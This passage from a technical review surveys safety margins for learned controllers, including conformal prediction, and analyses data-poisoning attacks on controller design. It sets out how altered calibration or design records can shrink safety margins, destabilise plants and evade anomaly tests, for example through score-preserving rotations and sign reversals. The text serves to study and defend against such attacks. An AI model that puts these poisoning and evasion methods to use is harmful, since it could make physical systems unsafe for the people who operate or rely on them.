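The researchers knew the norm of these artificial functions, but nobody knows it for a real plant. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers cannot at present derive a reliable limit on the norm from the knowledge they usually have. Choosing a very large $B$ to be safe can make the band so wide that the algorithm finds no new setting it may try, and it is hard to judge how large $B$ needs to be.

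Measurements alone do not determine a function's norm, because infinitely many functions pass through the same points, and the one that varies least has the smallest norm. The real plant may have a narrow resonance between two tested speeds, which would make its norm larger. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) notes that finite data in general give only an underestimate. The paper's method samples the function more and more densely, tracks how the underestimate grows and extrapolates to its limit. It requires a somewhat smoother function than the usual bound does, and noise-free readings that are safe to take. These conditions can hold when engineers approximate a predictive controller that already exists in software, but they are unlikely to hold when engineers measure a machine.

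Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate an upper bound on an unknown function's norm from noisy data. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements, calculates their norms and picks a value near the top of the list. They prove that this value exceeds the true norm with high probability, and they used the method to tune a controller on a real inverted pendulum. The proof assumes that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. A plant with an unusual resonance might not satisfy this assumption.

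Other recent work improves different parts of the bound. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) replaces assumptions about the noise distribution with a limit on the size of the noise, as in set-membership estimation. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) derives a bound for safe predictive control, but the engineer must still supply $B$.

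### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids both the noise limit and the norm. The engineer sets aside *calibration data* that played no part in fitting the model, and records the size of the model's error on each item. For $n$ such errors and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the margin is the $k$-th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil.$$

With 99 calibration errors and a 90 percent target, $k = 0.9 \times 100 = 90$, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. The next error, which will occur in operation, brings the total to 100. If nothing distinguishes it from the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90 percent probability of being among the lowest 90, in which case it does not exceed the margin.

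The *coverage* is the probability that the true error lies within the margin. The argument requires the old and new errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally probable. Errors drawn independently under unchanging conditions are exchangeable. The argument holds for any model, good or bad, and for any shape of error distribution.

The 90 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 errors, the coverage of a particular margin typically differs from 90 percent by about three percentage points. Engineers who want more certainty about their own margin have to choose a larger one. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* uses a stricter rule to do this. With 200 errors, it sets the margin at the 196th smallest instead of the 181st, and the engineer can then be 90 percent confident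 that coverage is at least 90 percent.

Because the method allows for an arbitrarily bad model, clean calibration data also give some protection against poisoned training data. A poisoned model makes larger errors on the calibration data, so the margin widens to match. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) simulated 100 contributors, 20 of them malicious, who jointly trained and calibrated a model. A defence that cleaned only the calibration data kept coverage near its 90 percent target, but its margins were 1.8 times as wide as those of a method that also limited the damage during training. Clean calibration data do not protect against a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in them.

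### Poisoned calibration data

Suppose an attacker alters the nine largest of the 99 calibration errors so that they become the nine smallest. The 90th entry in the sorted list is now the original 81st, and a new error falls below that value with probability 81 percent. Errors now exceed the margin nearly twice as often, 19 percent of the time instead of 10, but the engineer still calculates 90 percent coverage.

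The effect depends strongly on which errors change:

| Change to nine of the 99 errors | Resulting margin | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90th smallest | 90% |
| Nine random errors become zero | 81st smallest of the 90 genuine errors | 89% |
| The nine largest become zero | original 81st smallest | 81% |
| The engineer deletes the nine largest as outliers | original 82nd smallest | 82% |
| Nine random errors become enormous | largest of the 90 genuine errors | 99% |

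Much of the theory covers random corruption. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) assumes that each calibration record has a probability $\delta$ of coming from an arbitrary false source. In the worst case, the miss rate then rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/(1-\delta)$, which for nine records in 99 means from 10 to 11 percent. An engineer can make the small correction of aiming for a miss rate of $\alpha(1-\delta)$, but this does not protect against someone who reads the file and chooses which nine records to alter. To withstand nine such alterations, the engineer would have to use the largest of the 99 reported errors as the margin. If nobody has tampered with the data, coverage is then 99 percent and the margin may be much wider than necessary. Against ten such alterations, even the largest reported error is not a high enough margin.

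How much the margin shrinks in centimetres or degrees depends on how the errors are distributed. Zhang and colleagues show that a given level of contamination moves the margin further when few errors lie near it, which is common for strict margins because they are determined by rare, large errors.

An attacker may also want to make the margin too large. In simulations by Lari and colleagues, malicious contributors who reported the highest possible errors made the margins of an undefended system 2.2 times as wide as those of the defended one. Coverage rose to about 93 percent, so the system became no less safe by that measure. But a margin that wide may leave a predictive controller without a valid plan.

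The obvious defence is to delete suspicious records. The table shows how this can go wrong even with clean data: an engineer who discards the nine largest errors as outliers does almost as much damage as the attacker. Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, analyses such filters. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records is false and the filter keeps a share $p_c$ of the clean records and $p_d$ of the false ones, the false fraction afterwards is

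$$\frac{\varepsilon\,p_d}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_c + \varepsilon\,p_d}.$$

If 10 percent of the records are false, a filter that keeps 95 percent of the clean records and 20 percent of the false ones reduces the false share to about 2 percent, while a filter that keeps the same share of both leaves it at 10 percent. Wang recommends judging a record by something unrelated to the size of its error, such as whether its inputs look unusual. That does not help if the attacker changed only the recorded outcomes, and Wang's guarantees do not cover an attacker who has seen the calibration sample.

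Lari and colleagues compare contributors instead of records. Each contributor sends a histogram of errors, and the server discards the contributors whose histograms differ most from the rest. This reliably identified the malicious contributors, but they had reported only zeros, only ones or random high values. A contributor who removed just the largest errors from an otherwise honest histogram would be harder to detect. The method also requires the number of malicious contributors as an input, although Lari and colleagues mention a statistical rule that could remove this requirement.

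Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, prove a guarantee that holds under a limited number of arbitrary changes to the data, even if the attacker knows all the data. They divide the calibration data into separate parts, calibrate on each part and combine the results by vote. An altered record affects only the part that contains it, or two parts if the alteration moves it to another, so an attacker has to change records in many parts to change the result. Each part needs at least nine errors for a 90 percent target, and at least 99 for a 99 percent target. They tested the method on image classification, where the output is a list of possible labels. A control system needs a numerical margin, so the vote would have to take another form.

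Some controllers instead update the margin during operation, widening it after a miss. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026), the long-run guarantee of such methods depends on correct reports of past misses and can degrade severely when noise, communication failures or an attacker corrupts those reports.

### Changed conditions and long journeys

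Exchangeability can also fail without tampering, as when the weather changes. The *total variation distance* between two sets of conditions is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. Coverage is the probability that the error is within the margin, so it can fall by at most this distance. Suppose a car spends 15 percent of its time in conditions that the calibration data did not include, and the rest in familiar ones. The distance is then at most 0.15, and a 90 percent margin keeps at least 75 percent coverage. If every error in the new conditions exceeds the margin, coverage is $0.85 \times 0.9 = 76.5$ percent, close to that minimum.

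For camera images, the distance is often too crude. A computer can tell almost any wet road from a dry one, so the distance between the two sets of images is close to 1 and the floor on coverage is zero, even if the network estimates the car's position equally well on both. Wang's analysis gives a better floor by comparing only the sizes of the errors. For each size, it subtracts the share of operating errors below that size from the share of calibration errors below it. Coverage falls by at most the largest of these differences. But an engineer needs the operating errors to calculate this floor, and they are unknown before deployment.

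Even when conditions stay the same, a margin with high coverage at each step can be likely to fail at some point during a journey. If each step has 99 percent coverage and the steps are independent, the probability that the error stays within the margin for 100 steps in a row is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, and 100 steps is only ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second. Reaching 99 percent for all 100 steps would require about 99.99 percent coverage at each step, and conformal prediction needs at least about 10,000 calibration errors to give a finite margin at that level.

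Real errors are correlated from one step to the next. A camera that misreads a wet road will probably misread it again a tenth of a second later. For the same coverage per step, correlated errors produce excursions on fewer journeys than independent errors would, but each excursion lasts longer. Longer excursions are more dangerous in a loop that has become unstable, because the deviation has more time to grow.

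Engineers can avoid the problem by calibrating on whole runs. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* records the largest error in each run and applies the conformal rule to those maxima. The steps within a run may then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. But each run supplies only one calibration error, so a 90 percent guarantee needs at least nine runs and a 99.9 percent guarantee at least 999. With this method, engineers would need records of about a billion one-hour flights to certify a system to aviation's threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours.

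### When the controller changes the errors

Calibrating on whole journeys still assumes that the same controller drives the plant before and after calibration. But engineers estimate the margin to design a new controller, which takes the plant into different states and sends it different commands. The model may then make different errors from those used to set the margin.

The same paper gives an example in which this reverses the result. The model predicts that the state's velocity equals the command, $\dot x = u$, but the real plant follows $\dot x = -(1+x)u$, so it moves the opposite way. The system is safe as long as $x$ is not negative. In each calibration run, the state starts at a random value between 0 and 1, and the controller sends a constant command of $-0.3$ for two seconds. The state rises and every run is safe. The largest error is below 1.34 in 90 percent of runs, so the engineer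 adopts 1.34 as the margin.

The redesigned controller uses the model to push the state away from zero, and pushes harder to allow for the margin. From the same starting points, its first commands are between 0.84 and 1.34. But the plant moves towards zero and past it, so every run is unsafe. The model error grows with the size of the command and exceeds the margin at some point in every run, instead of staying within it in 90 percent of runs. A larger margin would have made the commands, and hence the errors, even larger.

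A margin estimated under one controller can be too small after a redesign, even when the model's faults are less serious than getting the direction of motion wrong. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, a margin from a single calibration gave 67 percent coverage under the redesigned controller, against a target of 90 percent. Recalibrating after each redesign, without allowing for the change that the next redesign would bring, raised coverage to 87 percent. The robot still avoided the obstacles in all these runs. The margin allowed for errors in the worst direction, and the actual errors were evidently less harmful.

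The paper's remedy is to update the controller in stages. After each round of calibration, the engineer adds an allowance for how much the next controller could increase the error, and chooses a new margin that includes it. Coverage in the maze rose to 99.8 percent. The allowance depends on how sharply the real plant responds to changes in state and command, so this form of conformal prediction again needs a slope limit. The allowance also grows exponentially with the length of the run, so it can become very large.

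*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) instead considers perception systems such as a camera that guides a taxiing aircraft. It divides the situation into a finite number of states, for instance positions relative to the centreline, and estimates the network's error rates separately for each one. A new controller may visit some states more often than before, but this does not change the error rates within a state. Where the recordings contain few examples of a state, the method produces a wide interval for its error rates. Rain on the lens, however, changes the error rates within each state. The guarantee then holds only if the new rates still lie inside the intervals calculated from the old recordings.

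## What has been proved about poisoned design data

Poisoned calibration data can make a margin too small. An attacker can also alter the records that engineers use to design the controller, and the controller may then destabilise the plant. In 2021, Russo and Proutiere searched numerically for small changes to such records, and some of the changes they found made their simulated control loops unstable. More vigorous test commands normally help the designer, but in these simulations they could also make the attack more effective. A successful search on one simulated plant doesn't prove whether the attack would work on other plants or whether a careful engineer would notice the changes. Three papers from 2026 prove general results on both points.

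### Shifting the apparent dynamics

Digge and colleagues consider a designer who experiments on a plant with unknown linear dynamics, sending it known commands and recording all its states. An attacker, who does not know the dynamics either, then rewrites the recorded states. The attacker leaves the commands alone because the designer chose them and would notice a change more easily. The designer uses the altered records to calculate a fixed gain that stabilises the plant they describe, then installs it on the real plant.

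The alteration makes the plant's dynamics appear shifted by a fixed amount $s$. The balanced pole in the earlier example has $a = 1.2$, so with $s = 2$ it appears to have $a = 3.2$. A gain of 3.1 then looks safe, because the loop factor should be $3.2 - 3.1 = 0.1$ and a tilt should shrink by 90 percent in one step. On the real pole the factor is $1.2 - 3.1 = -1.9$, so the pole swings to the other side at every step with nearly twice the tilt.

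No other gain that suits the data would work either. Since a gain has to lie within 1 of $a$, gains that suit 3.2 lie between 2.2 and 4.2, and gains that suit 1.2 lie between 0.2 and 2.2, so the two ranges do not overlap. In general, let $\lambda$ be the real loop factor. The apparent one is $\lambda + s$, and the designer makes sure that $|\lambda + s| < 1$. It follows that

$$|\lambda| \ge |s| - |\lambda + s| > |s| - 1,$$

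so $|\lambda|$ exceeds 1 whenever $|s|$ is at least 2.

In a system with several states, the eigenvalues of the loop replace the loop factor, and each gives the growth per step of one pattern of movement. The alteration shifts every eigenvalue by $s$, so the same inequality applies to all of them, and every pattern of movement in the real loop grows. The attacker only needs to know that the designer will stabilise the apparent plant, not how.

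Digge and colleagues prove that if $|s|$ is below 2, some gain stabilises both the apparent plant and the real one. But the designer has no reason to choose such a gain. With $s = 1.5$, the estimate from the data is 2.7, and gains between 1.7 and 2.2 work for both plants. A designer who wants to remove the tilt in a single step would choose a gain of 2.7, which gives a real loop factor of $-1.5$. With this design method, any shift larger than 1 destabilises the pole.

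Digge and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated chemical reactor with four states and two commands, using a record of 15 steps. The design software reported that it had found a stabilising controller, but the reactor diverged when they installed it. The attack also worked with moderate measurement noise.

A shift of 2 is large, and an engineer might well notice it. If $a$ were 3.2, a pole with an initial tilt of a tenth of a degree would lean by more than 30 degrees after five steps, and anyone who had watched the real pole fall would doubt the record. In the reactor simulation, the altered states grew exponentially and soon bore little resemblance to the true ones. Digge and colleagues still describe the attack as difficult to detect, because the altered record is a valid record of some linear plant. A program that checks only whether a linear plant could have produced the record will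 find nothing wrong.

Rapid growth isn't a reliable warning sign, though. A shift of $-2$ turns 1.2 into $-0.8$, which describes a pole that settles by itself. The record then shows a free-standing pole flipping from one side to the other at every step while its tilt shrinks. A person who knows that the numbers describe a pole would see that this is absurd, but software that only fits numbers would not flag it.

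Design software often stores data as pairs, each containing a state and the state that followed it. In a continuous recording, the second state of one pair is the first state of the next. A cruder version of the attack alters only the second states, so comparing consecutive pairs would expose it. The more elaborate version keeps the pairs consistent but causes the exponential growth seen in the reactor simulation.

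The theorem covers fixed linear gains for a plant whose full state the designer can measure. It does not cover a controller that keeps learning during operation and discards a model when clean measurements contradict it.

### Limits on certifying the records

Shinohara and colleagues prove that no test on the records alone can certify them as clean if an attacker may have altered some of them without restriction. In their setting, the commands and the readings of some sensors are in protected storage, while the other sensors' readings are in storage that an attacker can rewrite. The designer knows which storage is protected, but not whether anyone has tampered with the rest.

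The proof describes two different histories that produce the same file. Suppose an unprotected file contains the pressure readings 3, 4 and 5. These may be genuine readings from an ordinary gauge, or the plant may have a gauge that reads twice as high, and an attacker halved its readings of 6, 8 and 10. Any test that receives only the file must give the same answer in both cases, so a test that accepts the clean file also accepts the poisoned one.

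Knowing that the attacker reached only one sensor does not help a designer who has to learn the model from the poisoned records. Spare sensors are a good defence when the designer already has a correct model. For example, if three thermometers hang in the same tank, two correct readings can outvote a false one. Yan, Markovsky and Lygeros (2025), in *Secure Data Reconstruction*, give the general rule that a system can tolerate $k$ malicious sensors only if the remaining sensors still determine its state after any $2k$ are removed. But the vote only works if the designer knows that all three thermometers measure the same temperature, and a designer who has to learn this from the records cannot use it to check them.

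Shinohara and colleagues also prove that a designer who wants the best worst-case guarantee loses nothing by ignoring the unprotected readings. If a plant fits the protected readings but not the unprotected ones, the designer can always attribute the mismatch to an attacker, so the unprotected readings can't rule out any plant that fits the protected ones. The unprotected readings may still improve ordinary performance if nobody has altered them.

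The consequence is more serious for safety limits. Suppose a cart must stay below a certain speed, and the speed readings are in unprotected storage. Under mild conditions, some plant consistent with all the records already exceeds the limit when the controller starts, so no controller designed from those records can guarantee that the limit holds, even if the real cart is safe. Shinohara and colleagues therefore derive the design rule that readings of every output with a hard safety limit should be in protected storage.

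### Repairing the records with live measurements

Shinohara and colleagues also propose a controller that can cope with poisoned records. It builds on data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which plans ahead without fitting a model. DeePC combines stretches of recorded commands and readings so that the first part of the combination matches what the plant has just done. The rest then predicts how the plant would respond to a proposed sequence of commands. For a linear plant without noise, the predictions are exact if the recorded commands varied enough. False data in some of the records makes the predictions false.

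Their version, Secure DeePC, starts by planning with only the sensors whose records are protected, and it enforces limits only on those sensors. It also adds a small random signal to each command and tightens the command limits to make room for it. Meanwhile, all the sensors supply live readings. Once the live commands have varied enough, the controller calculates how each unprotected reading depends on the recent commands and protected readings.

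The controller uses this relationship and the protected records of the original experiment to calculate what the other sensors must have shown. Wherever the stored readings differ from these values, someone has altered them. The controller then switches to ordinary DeePC, using the repaired records and enforcing every limit. Repairing the records this way does not contradict the impossibility result, because the live readings are evidence from outside the file.

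After the switch, Secure DeePC performs exactly as well as predictive control with a perfect model. The proof requires several conditions:

- The plant is linear and its measurements contain no noise.
- The live readings are genuine.
- The protected sensors are sufficient to determine the plant's full state.
- The controller can find a valid plan at the moment of the switch and at every later step.

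Noise makes the reconstruction inexact, and Shinohara and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Secure DeePC was tested on a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart, with sensors for the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle. Only the speed record was poisoned. In each of 20 trials the cart started from a random position. Ordinary DeePC became unstable in all 20. A version that ignored the speed record followed its targets well, but the cart exceeded its speed limit of one metre per second about 5 and 15 seconds into the run. With Secure DeePC, the cart exceeded the limit slightly at the start and then stayed within every limit.

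The theory predicts the early violation, because the controller cannot enforce a speed limit until it has learned how speed depends on the other readings. According to the theory, the live commands will have varied enough for it to learn this after at most 39 steps, or about four seconds. The simulation also shows that the method relies heavily on noise-free measurements. The random signal was at most 0.0001 newtons, while the command limit was 5 newtons, and noise from real sensors would probably hide the signal's effect.

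### Alterations that pass an anomaly test

A test may catch many attacks even if no test can certify the records. The usual test fits a model to the records and uses it to predict each state from the previous one. The difference between a measurement and its prediction is the *residual*. If the residuals are much larger than normal noise would explain, something is wrong with the data or the model.

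*Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) shows that such tests can expose simple tampering. In one example, the attacker replaces the recorded commands with random numbers that have the same statistical properties. The fake commands look normal on their own, but they don't help predict what the plant did. A statistic that measures how much the commands help was 233 for 1,000 clean samples and 0.15 for 1,000 poisoned ones.

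Other tests use the residuals. Russo proves that if an attacker's changes are unrelated to the plant's noise, they never make the residuals smaller on average and usually make them larger. Altering a state also affects both the prediction of that state and the prediction made from it, so neighbouring residuals tend to become correlated. In a simulation with four states, an attack that ignored these effects was easy to detect even when the changes to the data were small.

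An attacker who knows the tests can design an attack to evade them. Russo used numerical optimisation and the complete data set to design an attack on 500 samples that could change each test statistic by only a few percent. With a limit of 5 percent, the error in the estimated dynamics was still about 2, as large as the shift that guarantees instability in the work of Digge and colleagues. An error of this size does not necessarily destabilise the loop, but the tests did not detect it.

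In *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) determine exactly which alterations a standard test will miss. Their attacker intercepts each sensor reading and changes it before it is recorded, without knowing later readings. The designer calculates an anomaly score by finding the best-fitting model among those considered possible and adding up its squared residuals, weighting each residual by how unusual it would be given the normal noise.

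The attacker may rescale the states, mix them or add an offset, and may do so differently at each step. Tsuboi and colleagues prove that such a change leaves the score the same for every possible data set only if it is the same at every step and contains no offset. It must also amount to a rotation or a reflection once each state is measured relative to its noise, and it must turn every model that the designer considers possible into another such model.

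The first half of the proof shows that rotating the data leaves the best score unchanged. The rotation also turns the plant's apparent dynamics, so every model of the original data has a rotated counterpart that fits the altered data equally well, with residuals of the same size but in different directions. In the second half, Tsuboi and colleagues construct, for every other kind of alteration, a data set whose score it would change.

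In the simplest case, the poisoned data reverse the sign of every recorded tilt of the balanced pole. The pole still appears to fall at the same rate, but a push to the right now seems to move it to the left. The designer therefore chooses the command $u = 0.9x$ instead of $u = -0.9x$. The predicted loop factor is a comfortable 0.3, and the residuals are exactly as large as before. The real factor is $1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1$, because the controller pushes the pole in the direction it is already falling.

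Tsuboi and colleagues tested more general rotations on a simulated suspension system with four states, using 15 steps of noise-free data. They measured the damage by the *spectral radius*, the size of the largest eigenvalue, which must be below 1 for the loop to be stable.

| Alteration | Total size of the change | Anomaly score | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.924 |
| Random noise | 16.4 | 60,200 | 0.948 |
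| Earlier method, small change | 1.5 | 3,010 | 1.143 |
| Earlier method, large change | 21.4 | 22,100 | 1.234 |
| Score-preserving, unrestricted | 23.2 | almost 0 | 2.674 |
| Score-preserving, restricted | 9.0 | almost 0 | 0.990 |

With the unrestricted attack, deviations in the real loop could grow by a factor of 2.674 per step, although the anomaly score was nearly zero. The earlier method, which searched for damaging changes while ignoring the score, produced a growth factor of only 1.234 and a score of 22,100. But the new attack needs large changes to the data. When Tsuboi and colleagues limited the size of these changes, the damage decreased, and at a limit of 9.0 the loop was stable again. The earlier method destabilised the loop with a change of only 1.5, but the anomaly score would have revealed it.

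Russo's other tests would not have exposed the new attack in this simulation, where the test assumes equal noise in every state. A rotation therefore preserves the size of every residual, the strength of the correlation between neighbouring residuals and how much the commands improve the predictions.

The random noise in the table shows that the total size of an alteration is a poor guide to the harm it causes. Takaki, Cetinkaya and Ishii (2026) give a more extreme example in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Informativity for Observability*. They study a certificate of observability, which establishes that a plant's measurements are enough to determine its full state. In a simulated network with five states, changing one block of the data by 0.37 percent invalidated the certificate. The plant was still observable, but the altered data were also consistent with a plant whose state could change without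 affecting the measurements.

In this case the designer loses a guarantee, and perhaps cannot complete a design that depends on it. Takaki and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much their kind of attack must change the data when the data contain no noise. The limit is smaller for plants that are already close to being unobservable, so a defender can use it to identify vulnerable data sets. In the example, 96 percent of the alteration, measured by its squared size, affected one state close to the sensors.

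A defender usually cannot measure the size of an alteration anyway, because that would require the original data.

### How much depends on the designer's knowledge

The three 2026 results make different assumptions about the attacker and the designer:

| Work | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can change | What the designer does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digge and colleagues | the recorded data | all recorded states, by any amount | the plant's dynamics |
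| Shinohara and colleagues | everything | unprotected readings, by any amount | the plant's dynamics and what its sensors measure |
| Tsuboi and colleagues | the plant, the design method and the test | all state readings, as they arrive | how commands affect the plant |

The proof that tampering can be undetectable does not assume that the attacker knows everything. An attacker can halve a gauge's readings without knowing anything about the plant, and the proof works because the designer does not know the gauge's scale. Finding the most damaging rotation does require knowledge of the plant, but reversing the signs of the readings does not. The assumptions in the last column therefore matter more, and in practice engineers usually know something about their own machines.

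Suppose the engineer calculates from the length of the pole that $a$ must lie between 1.1 and 1.3. A data set that gives an estimate of 3.2 is then obviously wrong. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion has to keep the estimate within this range, which limits the error to 0.2, well inside the error margin of 0.5. This defence works as long as the range of plausible values is narrower than the margin, even if the engineer does not know the plant precisely.

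The engineer also needs the right kind of knowledge. An engineer who knows how fast the pole falls can detect a shift of 2, but not a reversal of signs, which leaves the rate of fall unchanged. Knowing that a push to the right moves the pole to the right is enough to detect the reversal. For a plant with a single state, no rotation or reflection can then go undetected, because a reversal is the only one possible.

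With more states there are many possible rotations, and one known fact may not exclude them all. If two of the states are a position and a speed, the position must change at the rate given by the speed. Most rotations would break this relationship, but reversing the signs of both states would not. Tsuboi and colleagues note that many common kinds of prior knowledge, such as a limit on how fast the plant's deviations can grow, exclude no rotations. They leave more specific knowledge to future work.

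Russo likewise recommends combining prior knowledge with statistical tests that do not depend on it, because that knowledge may itself be biased. But physical knowledge is often weakest where engineers rely on data most, as with tyre grip and camera images.

A supervised trial run at low power, with working sensors, can also help, and would probably reveal the problem before it caused damage. In these papers the attack ends before the controller starts, and in the pole example a real loop factor of $-1.9$ would become obvious within a few steps. The trial would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger does not appear during the test.

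### Trusted data

If physical knowledge is not sufficient, a defender needs some data that the attacker could not have changed. Yan and colleagues show how a designer can use a clean record to repair a suspect one. The clean record shows which sequences of commands and readings the plant can produce. A program then searches for a possible sequence that differs from the suspect record in only a few entries. They point out that recovery is impossible if the record assumed to be clean is poisoned too.

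If the attacker can alter arbitrary entries, their exact guarantee covers at most half as many false entries as the plant has outputs. For a plant with six outputs, that is three altered numbers in the whole sequence. The program may succeed with more, but the theorem does not guarantee it. An attacker who rewrites a complete file, as in the work of Digge and colleagues, far exceeds this limit.

*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) applies a similar idea to controllers that learn by imitating recorded behaviour. The method uses a small set of verified recordings to train a program that distinguishes them from suspect ones, and gives less weight to recordings that look corrupted. The designer does not need to know how the corruption happened, but the verified recordings must be genuine.

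A reliable limit on the size of the alterations would also help. Kaminaga and Sasahara (2025), in *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation*, assume a known limit on the errors in the recorded commands and states. They derive a test, which ordinary optimisation software can run, for whether a single controller can be shown to stabilise every plant consistent with the data. For common types of noise, the test finds such a controller whenever one proof of stability can cover all these plants. In the pole example, a single gain is enough if the data and the assumed limit together confine $a$ to a range narrower than 2.

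Kaminaga and Sasahara are concerned with noise, whose size engineers can often estimate from repeated measurements. An attacker with access to the file has no reason to stay within that estimate. Any limit on the attacker's changes would have to come from something that restricts the attacker, such as separate copies of the records stored out of reach.

Protecting all the data can be expensive, so Shinohara and colleagues suggest protecting part of it through encryption, authentication and physical security. Their results indicate that this part should consist of the commands, every output with a hard safety limit, and enough other outputs to determine the plant's full state. Russo mentions encryption as a possible defence, along with watermarking, which adds a hidden pattern to the data.

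The protection also has to begin before the readings leave the sensor. The attacker in Tsuboi and colleagues' work changes the readings on their way from the sensor to the recorder. If the storage system adds a digital signature only when the readings arrive, it will sign the false values, and every later check will confirm that nobody has changed them since. A signature added inside the sensor would reveal the change.

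## Experiments that poison the data used to tune controllers

The proofs show that poisoned records can lead a careful designer to a controller that destabilises the plant. Researchers have used experiments to test how small the alterations can be in practice and how well a feasible defence works, which the proofs don't show. Most of these experiments were simulations of small linear plants, but researchers have also tried one attack in a driving simulator and on a pair of laboratory robots.

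### Small changes to many numbers

*On the Robustness of Data-Driven Controllers for Linear Systems* (Anguluri, Al Makdah and colleagues, 2020) derives probabilistic bounds on a control loop's stability when an adversary randomly corrupts part of the training data. Russo and Proutiere then let the attacker search for the most damaging corruption. They simulated a flexible transmission, a standard test case, and tuned its controller on a record of 512 commands and outputs. The attacker could read this record but did not know the transmission's dynamics.

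With random test commands, the attack made 88.9 percent of 512 simulated loops unstable when it could change the commands by 20 percent of their overall size and the outputs by 5.7 percent. White noise that changed the commands by 20 percent had little effect on performance. Almost no loop became unstable when the attacker could change only the outputs, so Russo and Proutiere recommend strict integrity checks on the recorded commands. Such checks would not stop Digge and colleagues' attack, which does not change the commands.

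The percentages depend on both the plant and the attacker's search. When the test command was a single pulse, 47.1 percent of the loops became unstable if the outputs could change by up to 1 percent, but only 1.6 percent did if they could change by up to 5.7 percent. An attacker could destabilise at least as many loops with the larger limit, but this search maximised the tuning error, and the largest tuning error does not necessarily make the loop unstable.

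Sasahara (2025), in *Adversarial Destabilization Attacks to Direct Data-Driven Control*, looked for small changes to the data that would make the control loop unstable. The attacker knows the plant, the design method and the clean record, and shifts each recorded number slightly in the direction that brings the real loop closer to instability. Sasahara tested this on six simulated plants with fewer than five states each. In four of them, the changes destabilised the loop as often as random noise about ten times larger. For a suspension system and an aircraft's pitch control, they did so as often as noise a hundred times larger.

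A rough calculation shows why aligned changes are so much more effective than random ones. In one of the six plants, a set of three connected tanks, the design software receives 108 numbers. Suppose changing any one of them by the permitted amount moves the loop one unit towards instability. If all the changes push the loop that way, they add up to 108 units. Random changes of up to the same size mostly cancel, and their typical sum is only 6 units. A longer record would make random errors cancel better, but it would not weaken an attack that alters every entry in a consistent direction.

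In the tank example, the attack changed no number by more than 0.5 percent of the largest value in the record, and the altered curves looked almost identical to the originals. The controller tuned on the clean record removed nearly all of a deviation in one step, while the one tuned on the poisoned record made deviations grow by 0.16 percent a step. The tanks would have settled without any controller, so the poisoned controller was worse than none. At ten steps a second, a deviation takes about 43 seconds to double. Sasahara's search stops as soon as the loop becomes unstable, so its success rates include many loops that are only just unstable. A short trial run could miss such slow growth, although an operator would have time to intervene.

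Simple checks would catch this version of the attack. It changes the two stored copies of a state separately, so comparing consecutive data pairs would reveal the tampering. The attack would also get a high anomaly score from the residual-based check that Tsuboi and colleagues studied.

Keeping the data secret also helps. When Sasahara's attacker knew the plant but had to use an invented record instead of the real one, the changes had to be 10 to 100 times larger. They were still more effective than random noise in most cases.

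### An attacker who controls only the sensors

*Stealthy Sensor Attacks Against Direct Data-Driven Controllers* (Anand, 2025) studies an attacker who can read the commands but not change them, and who can replace the sensor readings. Neither the attacker nor the operator knows the plant, and the operator checks only whether the readings are too large for the commands that produced them.

In the first attack, the attacker picks a controller that would destabilise the real plant, invents a second plant for which this controller works well, and sends the operator that plant's readings. The operator's design conditions now accept the harmful controller, but they also accept others, and the attacker cannot determine which one the software will return. Digge and colleagues prove a stronger result, that every acceptable controller fails under their attack once the shift is large enough.

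The attacker also replaces the readings entirely rather than altering them slightly. In Anand's example, with three states and 16 steps, the false readings were in the same range as the true ones. If the operator sets a stricter limit, the attacker can scale the false readings down until they pass, so a check with only an upper limit can never rule out the attack. Anand adds that the attacker can keep sending false readings after the operator installs the controller, in which case the real plant receives no useful feedback.

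A second attack leaves the operator with a poor controller. Anand measures the controller's performance by a cost that combines deviations and commands. In a simulation, the attack raised this cost from 61.7 to 244.5, about four times the optimum, without triggering the operator's check.

Anand also discusses a defence for the special case in which the attacker adds the same offset to every reading. The operator chooses test commands for which such an offset could make it impossible to compute a controller from the data, and treats that failure as a sign of an attack. This gives little protection because, for any given test commands, at most one offset would cause the failure, and the attacker can choose another. Anand does not test the defence in an experiment.

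### A weakness at one frequency

An unstable controller may fail its first test drive. BADControl, an attack by Burbano and colleagues, avoids this by keeping the control loop stable but making it overreact to disturbances at one frequency. The attacker can later create disturbances at that frequency on the road.

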